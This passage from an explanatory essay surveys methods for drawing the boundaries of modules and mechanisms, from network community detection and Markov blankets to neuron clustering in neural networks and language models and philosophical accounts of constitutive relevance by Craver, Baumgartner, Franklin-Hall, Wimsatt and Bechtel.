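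The Constant Potts Model replaces the random graph with a fixed link density, chosen by the analyst, that a group has to exceed. Distant parts of the network therefore no longer affect whether two groups merge. The model meets a formal definition of "resolution-limit-free", but *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) points out that a method that returned each connected piece of a network as a group would also meet the definition, and would put the whole ring of cliques in one group.

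### Rival partitions and random graphs

Even where the partition with the highest Q is the right one, many others score almost as well. Good and colleagues consider a network of *k* groups of about equal size with few links between them. Merging two of the groups lowers Q by at most 2/*k*², which is 0.005 for 20 groups. If the 20 groups form a chain, there are 10,946 partitions in which each group is either left alone or merged with one neighbour, and all of them score within about 0.05 of each other. The number of such partitions grows exponentially with the number of groups, so the best partition is hardest to single out in the most modular networks.

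Good and colleagues sampled high-scoring partitions of the 482-node metabolic network of the bacterium *Treponema pallidum*. When they kept the nine largest modules in each partition and lumped everything else together, the average difference between partitions fell by only 0.05%, so nearly all of the disagreement concerned the largest modules rather than details. A biologist who ran the algorithm once would not have seen this disagreement. Comparing many high-scoring partitions, and trusting only the groupings that recur, is a reasonable precaution.

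A high Q does not show that a network has modules, either. Suppose 100 nodes form a plain ring, each linked to its two neighbours. Every part of the ring is the same, yet cutting it into ten arcs of ten nodes gives a Q of 10 × (9/100 − 1/100), or 0.8, twice the figure for the karate club. Moving every cut along by one node would leave Q unchanged. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, showed that random graphs have modularity too. The chance term in Q describes the average random graph, but the algorithm searches a huge number of partitions for the one with the highest Q, which can reflect accidental clumps. A fair test is therefore to run the same search on randomised versions of the network and check whether the real one scores higher. The size of the network also matters. Good and colleagues cite a graph of 118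 million web pages with a Q of at least 0.984, and caution that such a value may not mean the graph is particularly modular.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

*The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* (Peel, Larremore and Clauset, 2016) proves two results that limit what any algorithm can do about these failures. First, different underlying groupings can generate exactly the same graph, so no algorithm can determine from the graph alone which grouping produced it. Second, a "no free lunch" theorem shows that all algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible pairing of a graph with a correct partition, so none is best for every task.

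The average includes tasks in which the correct partition has nothing to do with the links. It does not apply to a scientist who has reason to expect densely linked groups, and for her some algorithms are better than others. The theorem rules out choosing an algorithm without assuming anything about the kind of structure sought. It does not prove that modules are unreal or that all partitions of a given network are equally good, and Peel and colleagues still call community detection a powerful tool.

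They also object to the usual practice of grading an algorithm by comparing its groups with known labels for the nodes, such as which side each karate club member joined. A mismatch may mean the algorithm failed, but it may also mean the friendships reflect something else, such as who trained on the same evenings.

### Fitting a model of the network

Statisticians address the problem of random graphs by making their assumptions explicit. A stochastic block model assumes that every node belongs to a group, and that the probability of a link between two nodes depends only on their groups. As *Finite size analysis of the detectability limit of the stochastic block model* (2017) explains, fitting the model means finding the partition and the table of link probabilities that best describe the observed network. The model can also describe groups that are not densely linked inside, such as a periphery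 whose nodes link to a core but hardly ever to each other.

More groups always allow a closer fit, so the analyst needs a penalty for complexity. Tiago Peixoto's *Bayesian stochastic blockmodeling* (2017) covers an approach based on description length, the number of bits needed to write down both the partition and the network:

Σ = −log₂ P(network | partition) − log₂ P(partition)

By Bayes' rule, the partition with the smallest Σ is also the most probable one given the network.

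Suppose a network has eight nodes and 12 links. Describing it without groups takes about 30 bits: 5 to state the number of links and 25 to say which of the roughly 30 million possible networks it is. If the network consists of two separate cliques of four, we can use 8 bits to assign the nodes to groups and about 10 to state how many links fall inside each group and between them. Only one network fits that description, so the total is 18 bits, and the groups make the description shorter. Suppose instead that the 12 links fell at random, with three inside one group, two inside the other and seven between them. The group assignments and link counts still take 18 bits, but they leave about 3.4 million possible networks, which take another 22 bits to tell apart. The total is almost 40 bits, more than the description without groups needs, so the analyst should report no modules.

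This is a considerable advantage over Q, which gave the plain ring a score of 0.8. But the method can only select among the models that the analyst supplies. The basic block model describes many real networks badly because it ignores how much nodes differ in their number of links. Fortunato and Hric's *Community detection in networks* (2016) recommends a version that corrects for this. The basic model also has its own resolution limit, and can miss groups smaller than about the square root of the number of nodes. A nested version, which groups the groups in turn, lowers the limit to about the logarithm of that number. Since the no-free-lunch theorem applies to inference too, the method does well when networks resemble its model.

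### Boundaries from conditional independence

A Markov blanket is a boundary that depends on information rather than on the density of links. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) defines it as a set of variables that makes the variables inside it independent of those outside:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

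For a light bulb, the current through the fitting could be the Markov blanket. Once we know the current, knowing the position of the wall switch doesn't improve our estimate of the bulb's brightness. The idea comes from statistics, where people use it to identify which variables they can ignore when estimating others. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have since used it to say where a cell or an organism ends.

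Bruineberg and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object that this conflates two uses of "Markov blanket". A blanket in a scientist's model shows which variables in the model are independent, which doesn't imply that the system has a physical boundary there. *The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that both uses apply the same mathematical idea, one to static inference and the other to systems that change over time. But *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) argues that in a changing system, the absence of direct links between inside and outside does not guarantee independence.

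Another defence, *One person's modus ponens* (2022), cites a proof that almost all systems with very many variables have blankets, if the blankets may leak a little. This seems to weaken the case for using blankets to find boundaries, because if almost every system has a blanket, and perhaps many, finding one doesn't show which boundary is right. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), which defends the approach, acknowledges the complaint that many systems appear to have many blankets. It attributes much of the criticism to earlier work's focus on fixed blankets, and proposes blankets that can move, as the edge of a flame does.

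### Clustering the weights of neural networks

A trained neural network seems ideal for graph partitioning because its weights are a complete list of its connections. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) made each neuron a node and used the absolute value of the weight between two neurons as the strength of their link. This leaves out whether a connection excites or inhibits and which inputs activate it. They divided each network into 12 clusters, using the normalised cut instead of Q. This measure divides the weight of the links leaving each cluster by the cluster's total degree, then adds up the results. A low value means the clusters are well separated.

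To allow for chance, they shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled networks too. If a trained network clusters better than its shuffled copies, its clusters come from how its weights are arranged, not just from having a few large ones. Small image classifiers trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, often clustered better than all 50 of their shuffled copies. Large image classifiers reliably clustered better than 99 out of 100. But a medium-sized network usually did no better than its copies unless it was trained with both dropout and pruning, which removes small weights.

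Filan and colleagues also sometimes rejected their measure's result. Some networks had a normalised cut close to zero because a few neurons were almost disconnected from the rest. The researchers judged that this didn't reflect the bulk of the network, and retrained those networks until it no longer happened.

None of this shows that the clusters do anything in particular. Filan and colleagues trained some networks to classify two images separately and then combine the results, and others on two images of the same class. Relative to their shuffled copies, the first group was more clustered. That fits the idea that clusters arise from separate computations, but it doesn't identify the computations. A follow-up, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), tested clusters for importance (how much the network's performance depends on them) and coherence (how consistently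 their neurons respond to the same features of the input). Some clusters found from weights alone were both important and coherent, but these tests don't show what a cluster contributes to a particular output.

### Modules in language models

Every component in a transformer can read what all earlier ones have written, so recent researchers have mostly built their graphs from what components do on actual text. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, linked parts of three Llama-family models according to the cognitive skills those parts appear to support. Each resulting community of parts had a distinctive mix of skills. However, when the researchers clustered the skills themselves, the groups did not match standard categories such as memory or language. Training only the community relevant to a skill gave no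 clear gain in accuracy over training a random set of parts of the same size. This result is only indirect evidence against specialised modules, because the parts that perform a skill need not be the best ones to retrain.

The method can also build in the modular structure that researchers then report. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) divided the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models into groups that are active on the same texts. They set the number of modules in advance, to between 5 and 20, and assigned every neuron to exactly one. Their score also rewards modules of similar size, because maximising activity alone could give one huge module and many tiny ones. The number of modules, their similar sizes and their lack of overlap are therefore not discoveries about the models, though the modules may well be useful summaries of what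 the models do.

The strongest evidence so far comes from Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million texts and estimated which neurons most influenced each next-token prediction. They linked neurons that were influential on the same texts more often than chance would predict, and clustered the resulting graph with the Constant Potts Model at six resolutions. Unlike most earlier work, they also tested the clusters by ablation, on ten million new texts. A cluster passed on a text if removing it changed the prediction substantially and keeping it while removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers left the prediction mostly intact.

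One group of six neurons, spread over six layers containing 86,016 neurons in total, raises the probability of words that begin with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured changes in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities stay the same. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four neurons that rank among the most influential on more than 20% of texts gave 0.053. When the researchers kept only the group and then removed its members one at a time, no single removal made much difference, so testing neurons individually could have missed the group.

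Groups of at most 128 neurons passed the tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the new texts, compared with 3% for random groups. That is good evidence that some modules exist. Shilov and colleagues don't conclude that the model lacks modules on the other texts, because their results depend on the texts and on the resolution. No single resolution yielded passing groups on more than 5.7% of the texts. At each resolution, the algorithm also assigns every neuron to just one group, so a neuron that takes part in several computations will be missing from all but one of the corresponding groups.

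## Placing boundaries by relevance to a behaviour

Measures of interaction strength and link density divide a worm's nervous system into the same modules whether a biologist is studying how the worm feeds or how it backs away from a touch. Many philosophers of science instead start from the behaviour, and treat something as part of a mechanism if it is relevant to that behaviour, regardless of how strongly it interacts with its neighbours. They then have to say what counts as relevant, and which of the many ways of dividing the relevant material yields genuine parts.

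### Why visible boundaries are not enough

Many biological objects have obvious edges, such as a cell membrane, an insect's exoskeleton or a chain of mountains around an ecosystem. Kaiser calls these natural boundaries and considers whether a mechanism might be whatever lies inside one. In one of her examples, a muscle fibre contracts when neurotransmitters, the chemicals that nerve cells use as signals, reach it from outside. Calcium ions then flow out of a store inside the fibre and expose binding sites on one set of protein filaments, which lets a second set attach and slide past the first. A biologist who stopped at the fibre's membrane would include the sliding filaments but leave out the neurotransmitters that trigger the sliding. The mechanism by which a gecko sticks to a wall likewise includes things in the gecko's environment.

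A natural boundary also encloses too much, because a cell does many things at once and much of what is inside it plays no part in any given one. Kaiser concludes that being inside a natural boundary is neither necessary nor sufficient for belonging to a mechanism. The muscle fibre still needs its membrane to let some substances through and receive signals from outside, but these roles make the membrane a working part of the mechanism rather than its boundary.

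### Mutual manipulability

Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) contains the best-known test of relevance, mutual manipulability, which he modelled on experiments in neuroscience. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, illustrate it with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which moves backwards when something touches its head. To show that a sensory neuron called ALML belongs to the mechanism for this response, a biologist would have to establish three things:

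1. ALML is a part of the worm.
2. Changing ALML's activity changes the response. For example, the worm no longer backs away when ALML is out of action, or it backs away without a touch when the biologist stimulates ALML with a current.
3. Changing the response changes ALML's activity. The biologist taps the worm's head to set off the response, and records from ALML as the worm reverses.

In "bottom-up" experiments, researchers change a part, for example by disabling a neuron or ablating a component of an artificial network, and observe the whole. In "top-down" experiments, they trigger the behaviour of the whole and observe a part.

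Craver wanted both directions because either one alone lets in things that do not belong. In one task, for example, volunteers see the first few letters of a word and complete it. Nobody can do this if their heart stops, so the heartbeat passes the bottom-up half of the test. Krickel explains in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* that Craver excludes the heartbeat because changing how the volunteers complete words does not change how their hearts beat. The heart and the blood supply it maintains are therefore background conditions.

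Local blood flow in the brain shows the opposite pattern. It increases so reliably during mental tasks that brain scanners use it as a sign of activity, so it passes the top-down half of the test. But Craver writes, in a passage quoted in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025), that preventing the increase does not stop a person from performing the task. The increase is therefore a correlate of the mechanism and not part of it.

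Craver's stated rule is that a component is irrelevant if *neither* manipulation works. If only one works, Craver and colleagues call its relevance indeterminate. Only one works for the heartbeat and for the local blood flow, so strictly the rule excludes neither of them. Baumgartner and Casini argue that Craver needed a stronger rule, since his book repeatedly excludes things because a single manipulation fails. They seem right about what the task requires, because anyone drawing a boundary has to be able to say that some things lie outside it.

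The requirement that the component be part of the system causes a different problem. Kaiser points out that it conflicts with the fact that many mechanisms cross natural boundaries. The neurotransmitters outside a muscle fibre are not parts of the fibre, so the requirement excludes them before any experiment begins. A biologist could enlarge the system to include them, but that means choosing the outer boundary before applying the test that was supposed to locate it.

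### The problem of intervening on a whole

The main objection to mutual manipulability concerns its top-down half. Craver took his idea of an ideal intervention from the philosopher James Woodward. To test whether X affects Y, an experimenter has to change X without changing Y by any other route. A doctor who gives patients a new drug and also puts them on a diet cannot tell whether the drug caused their weight loss.

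A whole's activity consists of the activities of its parts, so nothing can change the worm's reversal without changing what some of its parts do. In 2016 Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued that this makes the intervention Craver needs impossible. If a tap on the head changes the neuron by way of the reversal, a whole causes a change in its own part. If the tap changes the reversal by way of the neuron, the part causes a change in the whole. Craver rejects both, because a cause has to be distinct from its effect and a whole is not distinct from its parts. For example, saying a sentence does not cause a person to say the first half of it. The remaining possibility is that the tap changes the neuron and the reversal by separate routes, which Woodward's definition forbids.

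The objection is to the claim that tapping worms and recording from neurons reveals a special, non-causal relation between a whole and its parts. It doesn't dispute the experiments themselves, which biologists can clearly carry out.

Krickel answers by dividing the whole into stages. Suppose a mouse is swimming in a pool, looking for a hidden platform. A left turn may cause activity in its hippocampus, a brain region involved in spatial memory, and this activity may cause the mouse to find the platform a little later. The turn, the brain activity and the arrival are separate events, so ordinary causation can link them. The hippocampus is still part of the whole search, but it interacts only with particular stages of it.

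### The no-decoupling account

Baumgartner and Casini turn the obstacle into a definition. If nobody can change a whole without changing some of its parts, they suggest, then that unbreakable link is what makes those parts constituents of the phenomenon. On the account they first published in 2017, something is a constituent if it belongs to a set that meets four conditions:

- **Parthood:** the members of the set lie within the phenomenon in space and time.
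- **Coupling:** every cause of the phenomenon that investigators have included in their model also changes at least one member of the set.
- **Minimality:** removing any member would break the coupling.
- **No decoupling:** the coupling survives however many further causes investigators add to the model.

Suppose a biologist proposes that the worm's touch-sensitive neurons are the only constituents of its response. If a drug abolishes the response by weakening the muscles while these neurons behave as before, the response is no longer coupled to the neurons' behaviour, so the proposed set is incomplete. Because the four conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, they also identify things that are not constituents. Craver's test does this only when both manipulations fail.

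Accounts of this kind require that *every* way of changing the phenomenon also changes a part. Krickel objects that researchers could confirm this only by trying them all. In practice, they can only infer it from searching for exceptions and finding none, and she doubts that scientists reason this way. She adds that a purely causal model, in which the tap affects the neuron and the reversal separately, always fits the same data. Baumgartner and Casini concede that their criterion works by inference to the best explanation, but reply that a purely causal model doesn't explain why nobody ever manages to change the phenomenon without also changing a part.

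In one of Krickel's examples, someone stops a car by smashing it with a huge hammer, which also breaks the windscreen. She argues that Baumgartner and Gebharter's earlier version of the account cannot exclude the windscreen from the mechanism of driving, because it requires only that each intervention change at least one component. The minimality condition appears to solve this. If the engine, wheels and other parts already maintain the coupling, the windscreen is superfluous and the condition excludes it.

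Her complaint about representing the whole phenomenon as a single variable is harder to answer. The electrical pulse in a neuron rises, peaks and falls, and a recovery period follows. Different components matter at different stages, so we can know that a component is coupled to "the pulse" without knowing which stages it helps to explain.

### Causal betweenness

Craver and colleagues' own revision, from 2021, does without interventions on wholes. They treat a phenomenon as a process that runs from an input to an output, such as from the tap on the head to the backward movement. Whatever lies causally between the two is a part of the mechanism. A top-down experiment then changes the input, which comes before the neuron's activity and does not contain it, so Woodward's rules allow the experiment. They propose that four results together are enough to establish that a component is relevant:

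- When the experimenter supplies the input but blocks the component, the output changes or disappears.
- When the experimenter stimulates the component, the output occurs.
- When the experimenter supplies the input and the output follows, the component is active.
- The component's activity is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in all of these experiments.

The last condition, matching, keeps experimenters from combining results in a misleading way. Suppose a tap makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, and an experimenter then makes the worm turn by driving the neuron at a steady 80 pulses a second. The experimenter has not shown that the bursts make the worm turn. Matching also strengthens the case against the heartbeat in the word-completion task. A stressful version of the task might raise a volunteer's pulse slightly, which would count as a top-down effect. But stopping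 the heart is a far larger change than any the task produces, so the results do not match.

The revision also drops the requirement that a component be part of some larger object. Neurotransmitters outside a muscle fibre can therefore count as parts of the contraction mechanism if they lie on the route from input to output.

Craver and colleagues say that these tests can miss genuine components. Some are redundant, like a kidney, since a person who loses one usually gets by with the other. Another example is the bottom bracket of a bicycle, the fixed housing in which the spindle between the pedals turns. Without it, pedalling does not move the bicycle. But pedalling does not change the bracket, and stimulating the bracket cannot drive the bicycle. Craver and colleagues still count it as a component because it takes part in an event between the pedalling and the movement.

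Baumgartner and Casini object that if failing the tests proves nothing, the tests cannot show that anything lies outside a mechanism. They cite work that uses the tests to argue that a wearable holographic display, and the holograms it produces, are part of its user's thinking about protein structures. Tests that can include things but never exclude them will favour this conclusion whatever the facts are.

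They also argue that "causally between" is ambiguous. If it means only that a causal path leads from the input through the component to the output, then the matching condition has no purpose. If it means that the component actually passes on an influence from the input to the output, then something can meet all four conditions without doing so. Their counterexample is abstract, but an imaginary worm with a touch neuron and a second nerve pathway can illustrate it. The second pathway always responds to touch, but the neuron behaves differently at three temperatures:

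| Temperature | What happens | Result the experimenter obtains |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | The neuron fires with or without a touch, and the worm reverses only if both the neuron and the second pathway are active | Blocking the neuron stops the response to touch |
| Mild | The neuron ignores touch, but its firing is enough to make the worm reverse | Stimulating the neuron makes the worm reverse |
| Warm | Touch makes the neuron fire, but only the second pathway makes the worm reverse | The neuron fires while the worm reverses |

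Someone who ran each experiment at a different temperature would conclude that the neuron carries the response to touch, although it does not do so at any temperature. Running all the experiments at one temperature would expose the mistake. Baumgartner and Casini recommend an existing causal test that keeps the background stable and holds the second pathway fixed.

The bicycle bracket is a harder problem, because better experiments won't solve it. If the bracket counts as a component because the bicycle could not move without it, then so do gravity, a moderate temperature and the friction of the road. To keep the bracket and exclude gravity, we would have to say that the bracket is part of the bicycle, which brings back the bounded object that Craver and colleagues had removed from the definition. The no-decoupling account treats the bracket as a standing condition and excludes it along with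 gravity. This is consistent, but an engineer might expect the mechanism that drives a bicycle to include the bracket.

Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, raises a problem about levels. If a mechanism is just the chain of causes between an input and an output, each link is also a mechanism with a shorter chain inside it. Replacing every link with its own chain, as many times as possible, leaves one long series of elementary events, and neurons and muscles would be convenient labels for stretches of that series. Kistler objects that this does not fit scientific practice, since biologists manipulate and measure whole worms and whole neurons as well as molecules.

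Kistler's solution is to match each technique to the size of the thing under study. To test the worm's touch response, a biologist touches the head with an instrument about as wide as the head, records from one neuron with an electrode, and watches the whole animal through a magnifying glass. Such experiments reveal only causal relations, but these can run between levels. The biologist first works out the causes and effects of each candidate part separately, then combines the results into a model with several levels, using the fact that the neuron lies inside the worm and fires between the touch and the movement. Kistler calls this a rough sketch. The method recovers the levels, but it relies on biologists already knowing that neurons are among the things worth measuring.

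### INUS conditions

Another group of accounts defines relevance by regularities instead of interventions. In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie analysed a cause as an INUS condition, an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition for its effect. Jens Harbecke and Mark Couch have applied the idea to mechanisms. For example, the neuron ALML cannot make a worm reverse on its own, but it may be enough together with certain other neurons and muscles, which are not enough without it. A different combination might produce the same behaviour in another animal, so the account allows one type of phenomenon to have several mechanisms.

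Kaiser doubts that the account can exclude mere correlates. Suppose the blood flow in some brain region rises exactly when its neurons are active. We could then replace the neurons' activity with the rise in blood flow in a list of conditions that together guarantee the behaviour. The list would still guarantee the behaviour, and the rise would not be redundant, so the blood flow would qualify as a component. To disqualify it, someone would still have to do the bottom-up experiment of preventing the rise and seeing whether the behaviour continues.

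Kaiser also objects that some versions of the account apply only to capacities, and she thinks it is a mistake to view capacities as what mechanisms explain. Other versions relate only types of component to types of phenomenon, so they depend on the disputed claim that biological kinds are real.

### Franklin-Hall's carving problem

All these tests start with a list of candidates, such as a neuron, a heart or a windscreen. Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, asks what makes a candidate a proper part in the first place. Her example is a neuron that releases neurotransmitters at one end when the other end is exposed to them. In the textbook explanation, neurotransmitters bind to channels in the cell's membrane, and the channels open and let in sodium ions. The resulting change in voltage opens more channels further along. When the change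 reaches the far end, calcium enters and small packets release their neurotransmitter.

Franklin-Hall then cuts the same neuron into four chunks, each about a quarter of its length. Exposure to neurotransmitters changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the state of the second, and so on to the fourth, which releases neurotransmitters. This account is true and describes organised parts that affect one another, but it explains almost nothing. She contrasts it with a model in which a harmless vibration of the membrane causes the release. An experiment could refute that model because it gets the causes wrong. The quarter-neuron model still seems to have the wrong parts, even though its causal claims are correct.

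She collects four requirements for real components from Craver's book. Quarter-neurons meet three of them easily:

- **Robustness:** different kinds of instrument should be able to detect a component. But instruments do not detect divisions into parts. An electron micrograph shows how dense the material is in different places, and the scientist who interprets it decides which regions are components. If the requirement applies only to a part's properties, standard instruments can measure those of a quarter-neuron too.
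- **Manipulability:** researchers should be able to use a component to change other things. They can do this with a quarter-neuron, since altering one quarter affects the next.
- **Plausibility:** a component should exist in the normal system and not only in diseased or highly artificial conditions. Every healthy neuron has four quarters.

The fourth requirement, stability, is more promising. A component should have a cluster of properties that persists as conditions vary. Franklin-Hall points out that what counts as a component then depends on how much variation the cluster has to survive. Quarter-neurons qualify if a little is enough. But if the best components are the most stable ones, biologists would have to explain everything in terms of basic physical particles, because proteins lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity.

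She therefore constructs an intermediate version, in which the properties by which a part contributes to a behaviour must remain stable under all the conditions where the behaviour does. For example, if neurons still released neurotransmitters at a temperature where the channels had lost their shape, the channels could not explain the release there. Quarter-neurons pass this test. A quarter-neuron changes whenever anything inside it changes, but only its relevant properties have to stay the same, and its ability to pass a signal to the next quarter lasts as long as the neuron's ability to respond. A workable test would need a principled account of which properties count, as well as a suitable range of conditions. Without that account, she argues, a theory of good parts depends on an unstated theory of good properties.

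Mutual manipulability does not rule out quarter-neurons either. Changing a quarter's input, or how it responds to that input, can change what the whole neuron does, and exposing the whole neuron to neurotransmitters changes the output of every quarter. The no-decoupling account seems to have the same weakness, because nothing can change the neuron's response without changing at least one quarter. Minimality removes superfluous members from a set, but it gives no reason to prefer a set of channels to a set of quarters.

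Franklin-Hall also considers accepting whatever parts scientists in a field recognise. She thinks this describes scientific practice without explaining it, like defining a species as any group that taxonomists call a species.

### What a defender can answer

Mutual manipulability does not divide a system into parts. A defender could say that it is meant only to identify the relevant material, but it does not fully determine the outer boundary of that material either. The whole front half of the worm would pass the test, because disabling it stops the response to a touch on the head and tapping the head changes what happens inside it. A biologist could shrink the region until it contained nothing irrelevant, but the test has no rule for when to stop, and the search could end with individual atoms.

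A better reply is that the explanation does not depend on where the cuts between quarter-neurons fall. It would be just as good if each cut were moved slightly or the neuron were divided into fifths. An ion channel cannot be redivided this way, because half a channel does not open when a neurotransmitter binds to it. We could therefore distinguish channels from quarter-neurons, without appealing to scientific custom, by checking whether a small shift in a part's edges changes what the part can do.

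Kaiser's discussion suggests a way to choose which properties should be stable. Proteins called ATPases occur in many mechanisms in different organisms, and keep their properties when biologists study them in isolation. A defender could require a component to keep its relevant properties outside the mechanism. Kaiser regards this as a common feature of components, not as a criterion. The requirement also cannot settle how finely to divide a mechanism, since atoms occur in even more mechanisms than proteins do.

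Quarter-neurons may be good parts for some purposes. Neuroscientists who simulate how voltage spreads along a neuron routinely divide the cell into short lengths and treat each as a unit. These lengths help explain how long a signal takes to reach the far end, but they are nearly useless for explaining why exposure to a neurotransmitter starts a signal. Franklin-Hall's description of the phenomenon covers both questions. A defender can therefore ask for a narrower description of what needs explaining before judging the parts, though someone still has to show why channels suit one question and lengths of cell suit the other.

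## Whether boundaries are discovered or imposed

A neuroscientist who divides a neuron into channels and one who divides it into short lengths can both explain something, if they are answering different questions. Realists about boundaries think that each question has a correct division in nature, which investigators can find or miss. Antirealists think that nature has no boundaries sharp enough to settle the question, so investigators have to draw them.

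### Descriptive and interactional complexity

Wimsatt (1974), in *Complexity and Organization*, compared a piece of granite with a fruit fly. A geologist can divide the granite into regions by chemical composition, density or heat conductivity. The boundaries largely coincide, because each grain is a crystal of one mineral with its own composition, density and conductivity. A biologist can divide the fly into organs, cell types, kinds of biochemical reaction or physiological systems, and these boundaries do not coincide. For example, the same cell type occurs in several organs, and one physiological system may involve many organs. Wimsatt calls each way of describing a system a theoretical perspective. A system is descriptively simple if different perspectives divide it along the same lines, and descriptively complex if they don't.

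Descriptive complexity is fairly harmless when causes stay within each perspective, because each specialist can work alone. In an interactionally complex system, causes cross between perspectives. In the fight-or-flight response, for example, a nerve signal triggers the release of adrenaline, which makes the heart beat faster and the liver release sugar. Someone who knows only the nerves, only the organs or only the chemistry of sugar can't follow the whole sequence. *Parts as proxies* (2014), which questions whether biologists can estimate how many functions an organism has by counting its parts, gives this response as an apparent example of a function that crosses the boundaries between parts. It adds that many or even most functions might do the same, though nobody has shown this.

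### Levins's three kinds of system

*Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (Wimsatt, 2006) relates this analysis to a classification that the biologist Richard Levins published in 1970. In an aggregate system, the properties of the whole are statistics of the properties of the parts, such as the average weight of the animals in a herd. Any interactions between the animals don't affect how someone calculates that average, but they do affect how a disease spreads through the herd. The same herd can therefore be an aggregate for one purpose and not for another.

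In a composed system, the arrangement of the parts matters, but investigators can learn everything they need to know about each part by studying it alone. In Levins's example, a coil, a capacitor, a resistor and a voltage source produce an oscillating current when connected in the right way, although none of them oscillates alone. An engineer can measure each part separately and calculate the frequency before connecting them.

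The parts of an evolved system have developed together and may not be obviously separable. Levins thinks it can be hard even to decide which subsystems are relevant. Wimsatt describes his work as an attempt to study evolved systems with tools made for composed ones. The investigator describes the system several times, each time as if it were a circuit with its own set of parts, and then traces the causal connections between parts in different descriptions. Nobody has to choose one correct set of parts, but the work of several specialists has to fit together.

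### Robustness as a test of what is real

Kaiser observes that Wimsatt can sound like an antirealist, as if parts existed only relative to a perspective, but that elsewhere he explicitly defends realism for a "messy world". In *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, Wimsatt's (1994) test for whether something is real is whether investigators can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. This is a broader version of the robustness requirement that Franklin-Hall discusses. If three methods each have a 20% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

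Biologists once took the mesosome, a structure visible in electron micrographs of bacteria, for a new kind of organelle. The finding was somewhat robust, since mesosomes appeared under a variety of treatments. But their size and number varied with how researchers prepared the cells, in ways that made no sense for a real organelle. By the mid-1980s researchers had recipes for producing or avoiding mesosomes, and strong evidence that the preparation had folded the cell membrane and so created the boundaries seen in the micrographs.

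Agreement between methods is much weaker evidence if the methods share an assumption. Wimsatt's example comes from models of group selection, in which natural selection acts on whole groups of organisms. Biologists who started from genes and individuals made simplifying assumptions, one of which was, in effect, that groups did not exist. In their models, group selection had no significant effect. The several lines of argument that seemed to confirm this result were not independent.

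By this test, the edges of a granite crystal are robust because several kinds of measurement place them in the same position. Many of the fly's boundaries are not robust, since a map of its cell types does not confirm a map of its organs. An organ can still be robust if an anatomist, a surgeon and a physiologist all find the same one by different means. Some boundaries in a complex system may therefore pass the test while others fail, which fits Wimsatt's preference for local tests of reality over a general theory of it.

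### Bechtel's argument that scientists impose boundaries

In 2015 Bechtel went further, claiming that "mechanisms as bounded entities don't exist" (quoted in Kaiser) and that scientists impose both the boundaries and the time scale on which they describe how a mechanism works. He bases this partly on work by the neuroscientist Shimon Marom, who argues that many biological processes are scale-free in time, meaning they have no characteristic duration.

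Levy and Bechtel (2016), in *Towards Mechanism 2.0*, explain this with the electrical pulse in a neuron. A neuron's voltage keeps fluctuating between pulses, and one pulse can affect those fluctuations, and with them the neuron's readiness to fire, for up to several minutes. The usual account instead describes a neuron that rests until a stimulus arrives, produces a pulse, recovers and rests again. Researchers who study a single pulse leave out its longer effects.

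The choice of cutoff matters much more when an influence has no characteristic duration. An investigator might ignore a pulse's influence once it falls below some fraction of its strength at 10 milliseconds. The table applies this rule to an influence that fades exponentially, shrinking by the same proportion every 10 milliseconds, and to one that falls in proportion to 1/*t*.

| Fraction at which the investigator stops | Exponential decay, exp(−(*t* − 10)/10) | Scale-free decay, 10/*t* |
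|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 milliseconds | 200 milliseconds |
| 1% | 56 milliseconds | 1 second |
| 0.1% | 79 milliseconds | 10 seconds |

Going from the loosest standard to the strictest doubles the length of the exponential process but makes the scale-free one 50 times as long. Investigators with quite different standards will therefore roughly agree about when the exponential process ends, while the end of the scale-free process depends almost entirely on the standard.

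Boundaries in space can be just as uncertain. Biologists first traced the daily clock of mammals to one region of the brain, then to individual cells in that region, and finally to a few genes and proteins within each cell. They also found that SIRT1, a molecule already known for its role in basic metabolism, counterbalances one of these proteins, CLOCK. Levy and Bechtel say that after researchers have identified a few parts of a mechanism, they often keep finding more things that affect it and also belong to other mechanisms.

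Bechtel still thinks biologists can explain things by mechanisms. He regards sharp boundaries as an idealization, which is literally false but helps scientists develop explanations. Levy and Bechtel add that such explanations hold only approximately. When the errors become important, researchers move the boundary outwards, though they can never include everything.

### Whether clustered modules supply a boundary

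Bechtel also offers a method for finding mechanisms, which at first seems hard to reconcile with this. In *Explicating Top-Down Causation Using Networks and Dynamics* (2017), he criticises a standard diagram of Craver's, in which a large oval surrounds the parts of a mechanism, and asks why it surrounds those parts and not some other combination. He argues that the phenomenon alone can't settle this, because one part may contribute to several phenomena and because there is no sharp limit to what affects a phenomenon.

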